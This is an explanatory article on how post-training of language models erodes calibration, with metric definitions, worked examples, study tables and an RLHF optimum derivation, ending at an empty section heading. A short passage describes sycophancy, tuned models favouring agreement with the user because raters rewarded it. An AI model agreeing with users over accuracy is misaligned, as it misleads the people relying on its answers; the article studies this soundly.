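# Whether calibration lost through RLHF can be restored

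## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

A predictor is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often its predictions come true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was a 70% chance of rain. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, gives a probability to every answer it could produce. Researchers use that probability, or another number between 0 and 1 obtained from the model, as the model's *confidence* that the answer is correct. In a calibrated model, 70% of the answers with confidence 0.7 are right.

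Language models that have only learned to predict text often come close to this standard on multiple-choice questions. The further training that turns them into chat assistants tends to make them overconfident. This matters even when accuracy is high. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time, but only one is less confident when it is wrong. A person or program can use that model's confidence to choose which answers to check, but the other model's confidence doesn't help find its errors. Developers rarely publish calibration results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found none in the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which showed a loss of calibration, is an exception.

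### From logits to confidence

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. For each token that could come next it computes a raw score, the *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

p(j) = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Four tokens with logits 3, 1, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04. Doubling all four logits raises the top probability to 0.96 but leaves the order unchanged, so a model can become far more confident while still ranking the same answer first.

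Multiple-choice questions offer the simplest way to measure a model's confidence. The prompt lists the options under letters and ends with "Answer:", and the researcher looks up the probability of each letter as the next token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's larger base models were well calibrated when they chose among visible lettered options, and less so when they had to write the chosen option out. A free-text answer can be worded in many ways ("Washington", "George Washington, the first US president"), so its probability is spread over all of them, while a letter puts it in one token.

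Some probability still goes to tokens that are not option letters. Chat models in particular often open a reply with "Sure" or "Certainly" (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026). A common remedy is to divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula. Suppose A, B, C and D receive 0.06, 0.30, 0.03 and 0.01, and the remaining 0.60 goes to other tokens. The confidence in B is then 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Applying the softmax to the option logits alone, as in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024), gives the same result.

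Open-ended questions need other measures of confidence. One is the share of repeated samples that agree on an answer. Another is *verbalized confidence*, a number or phrase such as "very likely" that the model writes when asked how sure it is. A third, *P(True)*, is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when the prompt asks whether a proposed answer is correct. A model may be well calibrated on one measure and badly calibrated on another, so any claim about its calibration has to specify the measure.

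### From base model to tuned model

A *base model* has been through pretraining only. Pretraining penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The expected penalty is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, a standard result restated in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017). Pretraining therefore rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct guesses.

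Training after that is called *post-training*, and it produces a *tuned model*. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses, followed by preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a separate reward model to those comparisons. The language model then learns to produce responses that score well on the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, without a reward model. Many recent systems add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from an automatic check that the final answer is correct, for instance in mathematics.

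### Measuring calibration on a hundred answers

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as the condition

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer can only be right or wrong. A model can be calibrated without being highly accurate. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 25% to each of four options on every question, which is perfectly calibrated even though it does no better than random guessing.

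In practice, a model's confidence takes many different values, so researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with confidence 0.95 and 40 with confidence 0.70. If 48 of the first group and 20 of the second are correct, accuracy is 0.80 in the first bin and 0.50 in the second, so the model is overconfident in both.

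A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Both points here lie below it, which indicates overconfidence. A basic reliability diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by weighting each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

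ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. For the hundred answers, ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17, where 0 is the best possible value.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

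Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

In the Brier score, each of the 48 correct answers at 0.95 adds 0.0025 and each of the 12 wrong ones adds 0.9025. At 0.70, a correct answer adds 0.09 and a wrong one adds 0.49. The total over 100 answers is 22.55, so the score is 0.2255. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

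*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence values, whereas ECE and the Brier score depend on the values themselves. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 68 correct and 32 wrong answers, which make 2,176 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 960 of them, the two are tied in 976, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in the rest. AUROC is therefore (960 + 488)/2,176, or about 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC measures *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The "AUC" reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) is a different measure, the area under a curve that plots accuracy against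 the share of questions the model answers.

### Why ECE values from different papers do not compare

The formula for ECE leaves several choices open, including which probabilities to use. Guo and colleagues use only the confidence in the model's top answer, while others use the probability of every option. Kadavath and colleagues include all options in their calibration charts but only top answers in their ECE, which they note makes it larger. Xiao and colleagues report both a "confidence-ECE" for the top answer and a "classwise-ECE" averaged over all the options. For open-ended questions, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) adds a "semantic ECE", which groups sampled answers and uses a group's frequency as the confidence.

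Papers also bin answers differently. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width. A good model rarely has low confidence in its top answer, so most of its answers fall into one or two intervals, and the other intervals give noisy estimates. For this reason, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses bins with equal numbers of answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, report both versions, and *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) fixes 20 answers per bin, so the number of bins grows with the test set. The number of bins can itself affect the ECE. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, shifts by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins, because the model's stated confidences cluster at a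 few numbers such as 95 and 100. Tian and colleagues describe an ECE that squares each gap before averaging, which changes the result for the hundred answers above from 0.17 to 0.0295.

Wide bins can also hide errors. Suppose half the answers in a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 have confidence 0.82 and are right 90% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.88 and are right 80% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the gap is zero even though every confidence in the bin is wrong by 0.08. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of cancellation and reports that the ranking of recalibration methods on image classifiers changed drastically with the choice of calibration measure.

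Published ECEs for the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, differ by about a factor of two. On MMLU, *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports 0.20, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report 0.38 or 0.42, depending on the prompt format, although accuracy is 57% to 58% in both papers. The choice between scoring only top answers and scoring all options can produce a difference this large. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one letter and is right 58% of the time has an ECE of 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 on top answers alone. With all four options, a quarter of the probabilities are near 1, and those options are correct 58% of the time; the other three-quarters are near 0, and those options are correct 14% of the time. Each group adds about 0.105, for an ECE of 0.21. However, *Mind the Gap* describes the top-answer method and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the all-options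 method, the opposite of what their values suggest, so even a paper's own description may not settle which method produced its values.

Prompt details add to the variation. In *Mind the Gap*, treating the space before the answer letter as part of the letter's token lowered the ECE of the base version of the same Gemma model from 0.074 to 0.017. ECE values are safe to compare only within one paper, between models or methods tested with the same procedure.

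### A distorted scale and a lost distinction

The model with the hundred answers is overconfident, but anyone who knows how often each group is right can easily correct the error. Replacing every 0.95 with 0.80 and every 0.70 with 0.50 lowers ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.196. AUROC stays at 0.67 because the order of the answers doesn't change.

A second model has the same 68% accuracy and gives every answer a confidence of 0.85. Its ECE is 0.17, the same as the first model's, and relabelling 0.85 as 0.68 also brings it to 0. But its AUROC stays at 0.5, and its Brier score falls only to 0.2176.

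| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, at 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.2255 | 0.67 |
| The same, relabelled 0.80 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.196 | 0.67 |
| Every answer at 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.2465 | 0.5 |
| The same, relabelled 0.68 | 0 | 0.2176 | 0.5 |

The first model has a *distorted scale*. Its confidence scores are too high, but they still separate a more reliable group of answers from a less reliable one. The second model's scores don't separate these groups, and remapping the scores can't fix this, because any rule that uses only the confidence must treat two answers with the same confidence alike. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number fitted on questions with known answers, can correct a distorted scale but can't separate answers with the same logits.

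A decomposition of the Brier score, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, puts numbers on the two faults. With answers grouped by confidence,

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better despite the name. *Resolution* measures how widely the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy. *Uncertainty* depends only on the overall accuracy a and equals a(1 − a), here 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176. The first model has reliability 0.0295 and resolution 0.0216, so its score is 0.0295 − 0.0216 + 0.2176 = 0.2255. Relabelling removes the 0.0295 without changing the resolution. The second model has a resolution of zero, so its best possible score is 0.2176.

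In real data too, the less informative confidence signal can have the lower ECE. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions. On 842 questions, verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.033, against 0.068 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The verbalized values were about right on average but separated correct answers from wrong ones poorly. Once calibrated, they stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set they never rose above 0.50.

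Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployed systems. That is reasonable for a user looking at a single answer, because a ranking doesn't show how likely that answer is to be right. But AUROC matters more for whether lost calibration can be restored. A confidence measure that separates right answers from wrong ones well can be rescaled if its values are off, while one with an AUROC near 0.5 has no useful signal to rescale, even if its ECE is good. AUROC describes only that measure, not the whole model, so if a tuned model's letter probabilities no longer separate its right answers from its wrong ones, its repeated samples, P(True) or internal activations still may.

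## How much calibration is lost, and at which stage of training?

### The first reports

The first measurements came from the companies that trained the models. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues tested four of Anthropic's base models, ranging in size from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tests were lettered multiple-choice questions from BIG-bench, a large shared collection of tests, and from four other sets, including MMLU. The largest models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were difficult for them. In almost every case calibration improved with model size, and it improved further when the prompt included a few solved examples. Calibration showed no noticeable correlation with accuracy across the BIG-bench tasks.

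The same paper reports "a quick experiment" on a model that Anthropic had trained from these base models with RLHF. The model looked very poorly calibrated on all three evaluations, but a single temperature adjustment corrected most of the error.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes two reliability diagrams that later papers often cite, one for the base model and one for the tuned model. Both cover the same subset of MMLU and include the probability of every answer option, not just the top one. OpenAI describes the base model as "highly calibrated" and writes that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The two models had nearly the same average score on the multiple-choice parts of the exams used elsewhere in the report, so the overconfidence didn't come with a general gain or loss in ability.

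OpenAI disclosed that it had used RLHF but gave no further details of the training method. It also published calibration charts only for the start and end of post-training, so readers can't tell from them which stage reduced calibration.

### Six pairs of models

Developers of open-weight models often release the base model alongside the tuned one, which lets outsiders repeat the comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this on MMLU with six pairs from three developers. They ran each tuned model both with the plain prompt they had used for the base model and with its chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. With the plain prompt, any difference from the base model comes from training alone. The table gives the ECE for each model and prompt.

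| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, post-training added 13.1 percentage points of ECE, and the chat template added another 2.7, only about a sixth of the total increase. The tuned models were more accurate, by 3.7 points on average with the plain prompt. Even so, the Brier score, which partly reflects accuracy, also got worse in all six pairs.

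The loss varies widely between models. With the plain prompt, ECE rose by 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.32 for Gemma 3 4B. Within each family, the larger model lost less calibration. Similarly, Luo and colleagues found that the ECE of tuned models fell steadily with model size on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions.

Size isn't the whole explanation, though. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B has about half the ECE of the tuned Gemma 3 27B, a model more than three times as large. The tuned Llama 3.1 70B has an ECE of 0.080 with the plain prompt, which is lower than that of even the base Gemma 3 27B. Post-training can evidently leave a model fairly well calibrated. However, the three developers used different data and methods, so these pairs don't show what made the difference.

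Closed models such as GPT-4o usually have no public base version to compare. Luo and colleagues measured an ECE of 21.2% for GPT-4o on MedMCQA (0.212 on the table's scale). Three much smaller open base models had ECEs between 4.4% and 9.5% on the same dataset. The gap is about as large as the losses in the open pairs, but it doesn't measure what GPT-4o lost, because none of the three is its base model.

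Closed models can also be so confident that many of their answers get the same score, and rescaling can't separate those answers. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%.

### Supervised fine-tuning or preference training?

To find the stage responsible, researchers need versions of a model saved partway through post-training. The studies that have used them disagree.

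Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, started from Meta's base model LLaMA-7B and carried out SFT and RLHF themselves. They measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

The SFT experiments compared two datasets, cut to the same size. A GPT model generated Alpaca's instructions and responses from 175 human-written examples, while volunteers wrote the conversations in OpenAssistant. Both datasets harmed calibration, Alpaca more than OpenAssistant, and the harm generally grew with each of three passes through the data. However, after one pass through OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, perhaps because it had become better at following the instructions in the prompt. Further passes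 reversed this gain.

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, the damage to calibration was much smaller, and further passes often changed the ECE by only about 0.001.

Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the model that had been trained for three passes on Alpaca, using rankings by GPT-4 in place of human judgments. Three passes of RLHF did not significantly increase ECE any further. This suggests that SFT caused the loss of calibration and RLHF added little to it.

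Luo and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They tested Tulu 3, a tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developer, the research institute Ai2, released a checkpoint after each stage. On MedMCQA the results were:

| Stage completed | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.9% | 0.237 |
| SFT and DPO | 25.1% | 0.282 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 25.2% | 0.282 |

DPO raised the ECE by about ten points. The ECEs had standard deviations of about one point over five random splits of the data, so the DPO increase is far too large to be noise, while the 0.1-point change after RLVR is too small to distinguish from it. The table has no row for the base model, but the base version of the slightly older Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 9.5% on the same dataset. This suggests that SFT added about five points, half as much as DPO, though the estimate is rough because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are different models.

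Several differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the RLHF stage to save computing power, and their own SFT results show that LoRA does little harm to calibration. Their RLHF result may therefore reflect LoRA more than RLHF. They also started RLHF from the model that SFT had damaged most, which may have left less calibration to lose. Finally, Zhu and colleagues used PPO, a reinforcement learning method, while Ai2 used DPO.

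The choice of base model or exam is a less likely explanation. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) also tested versions of the original 7B Llama on MMLU, using checkpoints from AlpacaFarm, a test bed for methods that learn from human feedback. Average confidence rose at every stage, whether accuracy went up or down. With the same base model and exam, preference training did make the model more confident than it was after SFT.

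These results suggest that both SFT and preference training can cause overconfidence, and that the share due to each depends on the data, the algorithm and how far training moves the weights. The ten-point rise in Tulu 3 is the clearest evidence that preference training can damage calibration more than SFT does, but it comes from one model on one set of questions.

### Why a stage can look harmless

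ECE can also hide an increase in confidence. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so a training stage that raises accuracy by four points and confidence by one lowers ECE by three points.

Results in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) fit this pattern. The paper compares the calibration of Llama 3 8B's verbalized confidence after SFT and after PPO on three question sets, each with and without written reasoning before the answer. PPO lowered the ECE in five of the six comparisons, which on its face is evidence that RLHF improves calibration. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173 when the model answered without written reasoning.

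Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.718 to 0.764 over the same stage. Assuming the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence is the sum of accuracy and ECE, and it rose from 0.926 to 0.937. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed because accuracy rose more. The same calculation gives a rise in confidence of between 0.010 and 0.015 in all six comparisons.

A second PPO variant in the same paper raised the ECE in five of the six comparisons. Its average confidence, calculated in the same way, was between 0.98 and 1.00. Its verbalized confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56. The separation was already weak after SFT, when the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.65. Two PPO runs can therefore have quite different effects on calibration.

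RLVR raises the same problem. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B and tested the model on five sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and the ECE of confidence computed from token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248. But their "positive calibration error", which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

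Under the formula in the paper, the positive error could never exceed the ECE, because it includes only some of the ECE's terms. The published values presumably divide by the number of answers in the overconfident bins, not by the total. If so, the model became more overconfident in the bins where it was overconfident, while the average over all bins improved. For verbalized confidence, both measures fell. These results don't contradict the flat ECE that Luo and colleagues found after RLVR, since the tasks and the ways of measuring confidence were different. But they show that an unchanged or lower ECE isn't enough to rule out a training stage as a source of lost calibration.

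The common phrase "calibration lost through RLHF" covers more than RLHF in the strict sense. OpenAI attributes GPT-4's loss to "the post-training process". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute the loss in their six pairs to "instruction tuning", but they use the term for all the training that turns a base model into a released chat model. The ten-point rise in Tulu 3 came from DPO, which involves no reinforcement learning. The evidence supports the broader claim that post-training usually reduces calibration, and that preference training, which includes RLHF, often causes much of the loss.

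### When base models are badly calibrated

The comparison also depends on how well calibrated the base model was. Most of the evidence that base models are well calibrated comes from multiple-choice questions with visible lettered options, and small changes to that setup can make their calibration worse.

Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above". Accuracy dropped sharply and calibration became much worse, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Putting five or even twenty solved examples in the prompt did not help. They suggest that an ordinary multiple-choice question only requires the model to compare the options, while "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each one is correct. But when they showed the same model a single answer and asked whether it was true or false, it was well calibrated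 except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. So the failure may be specific to that option rather than a general inability to judge answers one at a time.

The format of the answer matters too. He and colleagues tested base Llama models with no solved examples, asking for a bare letter such as "A". The models were underconfident because they gave a low total probability to all the letters. A base model continues text, and the text after a question need not begin with a letter. He and colleagues separate the two sources of uncertainty by writing the probability of an answer as a product:

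P(answer) = P(answer | format) × P(format)

Suppose a model has a 0.25 probability of replying with a letter, and when it does, it chooses B with probability 0.8. The probability that it replies B is then 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. A researcher who reads 0.2 as the model's confidence in B will conclude that the model is badly underconfident, although its probabilities over the options may be perfectly calibrated when it replies with a letter.

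Five solved examples raised the base models' probability of replying with a letter to nearly 1, and their confidence was then well calibrated. The examples had little effect on the calibration of the tuned models, which already tended to reply with a letter. The tuned models were overconfident in choosing among the answers, and showing them the format could not correct that. Across seven tasks and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, every tuned model in the study had a higher average ECE than its base model.

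Solved examples don't always improve a base model's calibration either. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023), eight examples lowered the ECE of the base Llama 2 7B from 0.102 to 0.053 on one task but raised it from 0.125 to 0.222 on another. A comparison that gives the base model examples on only some tasks could therefore make the loss from tuning look larger or smaller than it is.

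Small base models can be well calibrated simply because they assign low confidence to answers that are close to guesses. Zhu and colleagues tested the eight Pythia base models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on MMLU. All eight scored only slightly better than random guessing, yet ECE fell steadily as size increased because the larger models assigned lower confidence to their answers. More pretraining also improved the 1.4-billion-parameter model's calibration on MMLU, apart from a rise in ECE at the last checkpoint. Longer SFT worsened calibration in LLaMA-7B.

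Base models are much less well calibrated when they have to state their confidence as a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each model for a percentage for every answer option in turn, and the base models had ECEs between 0.17 and 0.52. For the base Gemma 3 27B, the ECE was 0.103 with letter probabilities and 0.521 with stated percentages. The tuned versions were worse still in all six pairs, so tuning reduced calibration here too, though it was already much poorer before tuning.

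Ma and colleagues report ECEs above 0.3 for every model in a set of reliability diagrams on the 2023 and 2024 American Mathematics Competitions, and they call these models "base models". But the starting models they name elsewhere in the paper, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already been through post-training. Papers on reinforcement learning often use "base" to mean the model before the new round of training, which may itself be a chat model. Their results therefore don't show that models with only pretraining are badly calibrated on mathematics.

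A tuned model's ECE can depend heavily on the difficulty of the questions. Before any further training, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.075 on MATH-500, where it answered 84.7% of the problems correctly. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where it answered 20.0% correctly, its ECE was 0.486. Its confidence fell much less than its accuracy, which left it badly overconfident on the harder problems.

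## Why does preference training make a model overconfident?

Much of the overconfidence comes from what the training rewards. Pretraining uses log loss, which favors accurate probabilities. When the reward is instead for being right or preferred, the model scores highest by always giving the answer most likely to earn that reward.

### Log loss and reward on the same questions

Suppose a model cannot tell a certain group of questions apart. Answer A is right for 70% of them and B for the rest. The model gives A probability p and B probability 1 − p. Its expected log loss is

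−0.7·log p − 0.3·log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, the loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. It rises on both sides, to 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 1.39 at p = 0.99.

Now suppose the model samples one answer and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. It is 0.58 at the calibrated value of p = 0.7 and 0.70 at p = 1. A wrong answer receives 0 whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%, so the reward doesn't penalize overconfidence.

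SFT uses log loss too, yet fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on either Alpaca or OpenAssistant harmed its calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) explains that log loss teaches a model the frequencies in its training data, which are useful as confidence only if the data represents the task. A fine-tuning set usually has just one response per prompt. Over repeated passes, the loss keeps falling as the model's probability for that response approaches 1.

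### The optimum under a KL penalty

RLHF restrains the push towards certainty with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was after SFT. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the tuned model's probability for response y to a given prompt, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. RLHF maximizes

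Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best π, define a distribution π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at its highest, zero, when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore

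π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

At the optimum, each response's probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. DPO aims at the same optimum but inverts this formula, treating β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward, so it needs no separate reward model.

When the penalty for departing from the reference model is weak, RLHF can turn a tiny preference into near-certainty. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) considers two responses, one of which 51% of raters prefer. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). A 51–49 split corresponds to a reward gap of log(51/49), or 0.04. Without a penalty, the best policy is to give the majority's response every time. With a penalty of weight β and a reference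 model that gives each response 50% of the time, the best policy gives the majority's response 51% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* used values that low, starting its PPO runs with a β of 0.01 for Llama 3 8B and 0.05 for Mistral 7B. A training run may stop before it reaches the optimum, so the formula gives the direction and limit of the change but not the result of any particular run.

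### Sharpening and bonuses

The formula shows when a single temperature can restore the reference model's probabilities and when it can't. Suppose that the reward simply follows the reference model's own view, so that likelier answers earn more:

r(y) = a·log π_ref(y), with a > 0

Then exp(r(y)/β) equals π_ref(y) to the power a/β, and the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + a/β)

Raising a model's probabilities to a power above 1 sharpens them, so the most likely answer gains probability at the expense of the others. Logits are log-probabilities plus a constant, so sharpening multiplies the differences between them by the exponent, 1 + a/β. Dividing the logits by T = 1 + a/β restores the original distribution exactly.

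If the reward favors particular answers for some other reason, such as raters liking how they sound, each favored answer gets its own bonus, and no single temperature can remove these bonuses. The table shows both kinds of change for a reference model that gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Sharpened, power 2.5 | 0.842 | 0.149 | 0.010 |
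| Sharpened, then T = 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Bonus of r/β = 2 for C | 0.366 | 0.183 | 0.451 |
| Bonus for C, then T = 2.5 | 0.352 | 0.266 | 0.382 |

If the reference model was calibrated, C is right 10% of the time on questions like this one. The model with the bonus chooses C with 45% confidence. A higher temperature brings the three probabilities closer together, but C remains the most likely answer, so its probability can't fall below one third.

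A bonus distorts a model's probabilities even when it leaves the answers in the same order. If answers A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a bonus for A can change them to 0.917, 0.062 and 0.021. A temperature of about 3.9 restores the original 2:1 ratio between A and B, but it shrinks the 3:1 ratio between B and C to 1.3:1.

A reward for correctness falls between these two cases. If the reference model is calibrated, the average reward for an answer equals its probability, so r(y) = π_ref(y). More likely answers get larger boosts and the order stays the same, but the boosts don't grow in proportion to the log-probabilities. At β = 0.5, the probabilities in the example become 0.749, 0.205 and 0.046. Restoring the ratio of A to B takes a temperature of 1.87, while restoring the ratio of B to C takes 1.36, so no single temperature restores both, though one can still remove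 much of the error.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is a realistic example of a bonus. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces it to raters who favor agreement, a bias that the reward model then learns. Agreeing responses become more common after tuning exactly when their average value of exp(r/β) is higher than that of the other responses. The bonus goes to whichever answer the user has suggested, so the damage to calibration changes from one conversation to the next.

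### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues (2024) use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case in which a tuned model almost entirely ignores a minority preference. They argue that the KL penalty contributes to the problem even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. If 70% of people prefer one of two responses and the reference model already gives that response a probability of 70%, the reward adds the same preference a second time, which raises the probability to 84% at β = 1. In the formula, the reward equals log π_ref, so a = 1 and the result is proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β. Preference collapse is therefore pure sharpening when raters and the reference model agree, though the reward can also change the order of the responses if they disagree.

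As a test, the paper replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability over many responses. This brought the tuned models closer to the preferences encoded in the reward model, reducing the KL divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. More than half of the mismatch remained in both models, so the penalty was only part of the cause.

DPO sharpens the model further because its loss keeps falling as training widens the log-probability gap in favor of the preferred response. The loss on a pair is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is β times the amount by which training has widened that gap. It is 0.69 at m = 0, 0.13 at m = 2 and 0.02 at m = 4. Preference datasets often record one judgment per pair, so a 51–49 preference can look the same as a unanimous one. Xie and colleagues add that the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses,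 so it doesn't tie the probability of either one to how often it is correct.

All this concerns preferences between responses, but the evidence of lost calibration comes mostly from exam questions with right answers. In their 2025 paper on restoring calibration, Xiao and colleagues argue that a model trained to put nearly all its probability on one response of a pair does the same with options A to D in a multiple-choice question, whether or not its choice is correct. The four tuned models they tested were overconfident, with top-answer ECEs between 0.142 and 0.201 on a mix of three multiple-choice datasets.

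This evidence is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it. They chose the four models partly for their poor calibration, and they report that Meta's own tuned Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated. A more direct test would follow one model through preference training and check whether its confidence in letters rises along with its confidence in preferred responses.

### Reward models that penalize doubt

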